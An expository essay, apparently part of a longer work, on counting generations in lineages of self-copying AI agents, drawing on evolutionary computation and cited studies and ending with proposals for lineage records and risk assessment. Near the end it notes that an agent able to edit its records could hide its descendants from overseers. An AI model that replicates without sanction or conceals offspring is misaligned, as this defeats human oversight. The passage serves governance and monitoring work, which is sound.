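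Mixing kinds of event also distorts the mutation rate. Seven of the 20 copies were altered, a rate of 35%. If we count only altered copies as generations, the rate is 100% for every lineage, however accurately its agents copy themselves. If we divide all 47 changes by the 20 copying events, we get 2.35 changes per generation, which is almost seven times too high because 40 of the changes stayed in the agents that made them.

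Seven is a more useful count than 20 for judging how much today's agent differs from the founder, because the exact copies changed nothing. It is still a rough guide, since one altered copy may contain a dozen new instructions, and a later copy may restore an instruction that an earlier one removed.

The weights changed twice, so the line has used three models, the founder's and two fine-tuned versions. But a safety tester who checks only the weights will pass 18 of the 20 copies as unchanged, including the five that started with new instructions. To estimate how much work it would take to review every change, the tester needs the total of 47. Even the memory edits are worth reviewing, since a bad one could stop an agent before it reproduces.

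Another weakness of the 35% rate is that a line of descent includes only agents that worked. In Hintze's three-generation line of retrained models, 17 of the 60 offspring were altered and all 17 failed, so the line contained only exact copies. Someone who saw only that line would have estimated the mutation rate at zero instead of 28%.

### Separate lines of descent within one agent

In the same record, the share of exact copies depends on which part of the agent is counted. If every parent sent both its identity files and its weights, each part was copied 20 times. The files were copied exactly 15 times (75%) and the weights 18 times (90%). The whole agent was copied exactly 65% of the time.

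Parts of an agent can also go through different numbers of generations. Many aphids carry symbiotic bacteria that live inside their cells and pass from mother to offspring. The bacteria divide many times during one aphid's life, so an aphid ten generations from its founder carries bacteria that are many more generations from their own founder. Biologists count the generations of a host and its symbionts separately.

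Suppose that at the 15th of 20 copying events in our line, the parent gives its copy weights from an unrelated agent. Those weights had already been copied three times in the other lineage, so the new agent receives the fourth copy, and the remaining five events bring the total to nine. Today's agent then has identity files 20 copies from their founder and weights nine copies from theirs. The agent is still in generation 20, because a parent in our line started each new agent.

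In some systems, only one part of the agent has a line of descent. Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same fixed model, so only the scaffold had a line of descent. Hintze's retrained models passed on only the genome, and the models that copied their weights directly passed on only the weights.

An inherited part can be smaller than a whole set of weights. *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023) describes "learngenes", pieces of a neural network that newborn agents inherit and then update through experience. The researchers recorded how many generations each piece lasted, so each piece had a history separate from that of any agent carrying it. Newborns with learngenes from generation 90 did better than agents that had started from scratch and were halfway through their lives.

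Separate counts matter most when the parts can go to different agents. As long as files and weights always travel together, whatever helps one spread also helps the other. If they can separate, what helps one spread can hinder the other. For example, if an agent is instructed to send its identity files to every agent it meets, those files could spread widely while the agent uses up the money it needed to copy itself. Some symbionts likewise harm their hosts when they can move to new ones.

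### Events with several parents

Developers can make a model by merging two others, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. If a new agent starts on the merged weights while the original agents keep running, it has two parents. If an agent instead merges another's weights into its own and keeps running, it has changed in place, even though the resulting weights are the same.

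A child with two parents, like DarwinX's merged agents, can have more than one generation number. If both parents descend from one founder, but the first is in generation 2 and the second is in generation 11, the child is in generation 3 through the first parent and generation 12 through the second. Likewise, when human first cousins once removed have a child, their shared ancestors are the child's great-grandparents on one side and great-great-grandparents on the other.

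An average is possible. If the merged weights are 70% from the parent in generation 2 and 30% from the parent in generation 11, the child's average depth is:

1 + (0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 11) = 5.7

This describes the child as a whole but may be wrong for any particular trait. If the founder had a habit of saving for rent and only the parent in generation 11 still has it, the habit reached the child through 12 copying events, so it had 12 chances to be lost. The longest path gives the greatest number of successive copies in which changes could have built up. If every agent has two parents, there can be 1,024 paths back through ten generations, so a generation number soon means little without a rule for choosing the path.

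An agent can also take a tool or skill from an unrelated agent without either of them reproducing. Bacteria borrow resistance genes in a similar way, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that this saves them from waiting for the right mutation. A bacterium that acquires such a gene is still the same number of generations from its ancestors, but there is now one more copy of the gene. Biologists often draw a gene's family tree separately from that of the organisms carrying it.

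We can do the same for a skill. Suppose a script for finding cheap servers has been through 30 successive copies among other agents when an agent in our line takes it, just before the line's 12th copying event. Taking the script is an in-place change for the agent, but it counts as the script's 31st copying event. The script is then copied along with the agent in the nine events from the 12th to the 20th, so it reaches generation 40 when the agent reaches generation 20.

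The boundary between a donor and a second parent is not sharp. If BobClaw starts a copy with its own files plus one skill from an unrelated agent, BobClaw is the parent, because it started the copy and supplied nearly everything in it. If each agent supplies half the files, it makes more sense to record two parents.

### Conventions in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who search for solutions by mutating and selecting candidates in software, count generations in several ways. In a generational algorithm, all individuals die at the end of each round and their offspring replace them, so each round counts as one generation (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021, *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*).

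A steady-state algorithm replaces only part of the population at a time, often a single candidate. *Learning Algorithms for Keyphrase Extraction* describes such a population as changing continuously, "with no distinct generations".

In 1975, Kenneth De Jong introduced the generation gap, G, which covers both cases. It is the share of the population that offspring replace at each step. In a population of n candidates, G ranges from 1/n, when one candidate is replaced at a time, to 1, when all of them are. Sarma and De Jong say in *Generation gap methods* that the name refers to the amount of overlap between parents and offspring, which can mislead because a gap of 1 means no overlap.

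Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, uses G to convert steps into generations:

generations = steps × G

With 500 candidates and one replacement per step, 20,000 steps make 40 generations.

This formula measures turnover, but it also gives the average number of generations by descent if the algorithm chooses both the parents and the candidates to delete at random. If the average candidate is in generation g, the average offspring is in generation g + 1, and the average candidate it replaces is in generation g. Replacing a share G of the population therefore raises the expected average by G per step. After 20,000 steps, the expected average has risen by 40.

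Individual candidates can be far from the average. After 500 random replacements, which the formula counts as one generation, about 37% of the original 500 candidates have not been replaced.

The formula can fail badly if the choices aren't random. Suppose the algorithm always uses the best candidate as the parent and always deletes the worst, and no offspring is ever better than that parent. Only the original best candidate reproduces, so no candidate gets past generation 1, even after 20,000 steps. A fleet of agents could behave like this if its operator made every new agent from one very successful original.

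Equal numbers of generations can also involve very different amounts of selection. Cantú-Paz measures selection intensity as the rise in average fitness, in standard deviations. Choosing each parent as the better of two random candidates gives an intensity of about 0.56 per generation. In a population of 1,000, deleting the worst candidate at every step gives 3.36 over a generation's worth of replacements, even if parents are chosen at random. This difference comes from selecting which candidates survive, which a count of generations doesn't measure.

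Many researchers count evaluations, meaning tests of a candidate, instead of generations. In *COCO*, which describes a system for comparing optimisation programs, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue that the number of evaluations is the only available performance measure with a general and meaningful numerical interpretation. Researchers can use it to compare fairly how much testing two methods need, even if a method has no parents or offspring. Because the count doesn't depend on parents and offspring, it doesn't show how many generations have passed.

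An experiment in *AgentGA* (2026) shows that scores can rise over many rounds without any descent. In this system, AI agents write code for competitions, and new agents normally inherit their parents' working folders. In a control run of 20 rounds, every agent started from scratch, and the system kept only the best solution in each of three slots. The control outscored 67.3% of human competitors on average, compared with 61.2% for a single agent in one long conversation. With inheritance, the figure was 71.1%, though the gain from inheritance alone is less certain. None of the control's agents descended from an earlier agent, so its 20 rounds were not 20 generations of descent.

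### What four works call a generation

Research on self-copying and self-improving AI uses several of these conventions. The last column of the table shows each one applied to our line of 20 copying events.

| Work | What it counts | Do parents remain? | Total for our line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Time steps, each of which moves the whole population one level down the tree | No | 20 |
| Lo and Zhao | Reproductive cycles, which they equate with "model or agent improvement" cycles | No | 20 reproductive cycles, or 47 if every change is an improvement cycle |
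| Hintze, on retrained models | Rounds of training a model and sampling its offspring | No | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, on the Darwin Gödel Machine | Iterations, each of which makes one new agent | Yes | At least 20, depending on how many other agents the run made |

Harris's and Hintze's generations are directly comparable as measures of descent, because each is one step from parent to offspring. Lo and Zhao's generations match them only if agents reproduce once per improvement cycle.

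In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's generation can't exceed its iteration number, and the true limit was probably lower because Zhang and colleagues ran two iterations in parallel on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. Agents made at the same time can't be parent and child, so if each batch had to finish before the next began, 80 iterations could contain at most 40 generations on SWE-bench and 20 on Polyglot. To compare the system's progress per generation with Hintze's, we would need to trace each agent's parents in the archive.

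### Records that would allow the count

To count generations outside a laboratory, someone would have to record them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a July letter to *PNAS*, propose that regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. It would cover five properties of a system:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
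- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in heritable form
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether rewards, competition or survival favour some variants
- whether it can reach outside resources such as browsers and cloud servers

These properties correspond closely to our three questions. Starting instances relates to whether there are new agents, persistence and variation relate to whether differences are inherited, and selection pressures relate to whether some agents succeed more than others. Access to outside resources affects whether an agent can reproduce at all.

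Rana and Singh say the assessment is urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Continual Harness has persistence and variation, but its revisions happen in place, so they add no generations unless a second agent starts.

The letter would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and deployment configurations. This list is broader than Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat model variants as genetic material, because it includes prompts and memories.

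A version history would not be enough to count the generations in our line, because it would miss the 13 exact copies, which created no new version. It would show the seven altered copies and, if it included every memory state, the 40 edits. The records would also need an entry for every agent that starts, giving its start time, the agent that started it and the source of each part. They would have to include failed offspring, or we couldn't measure copy fidelity.

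Without a record of starts, we could only estimate the count. Suppose we knew from other lineages that 35% of copies are altered. Seven altered copies would then take an average of 20 copying events, with a standard deviation of about six, so 14 or 26 would not be surprising.

Checksums would show which parts changed between parent and child, but someone would still have to choose which parts to compare. Among Hintze's retrained models, for example, a checksum of the weights would usually differ even when the genome was copied exactly, because parents pass on only the genome. A checksum also can't show whether a changed instruction is about saving for rent or signing emails with a fish.

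Rana and Singh's proposal is a short letter with no data. They call for explicit thresholds before release, including no autonomous acquisition of cloud resources, signed and revocable agent variants, and shutdown tests. None of these sets a minimum number of copies or a minimum copying accuracy for a system to count as a lineage that needs controls.

The duty to keep records also falls on developers, who may not see the copying. Records were easy to keep for the Darwin Gödel Machine because one program made every agent and stored its code. With BobClaw, the hosting company would know that a server had started, and the model company would see new requests, but neither would necessarily know that one agent had started another.

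An agent that can edit its own records could hide its descendants, so the log of starts would have to be kept where the agent can't change it. Rana and Singh ask for independent logging of high-risk tool calls, which would help only if those calls included renting a server and starting another agent.
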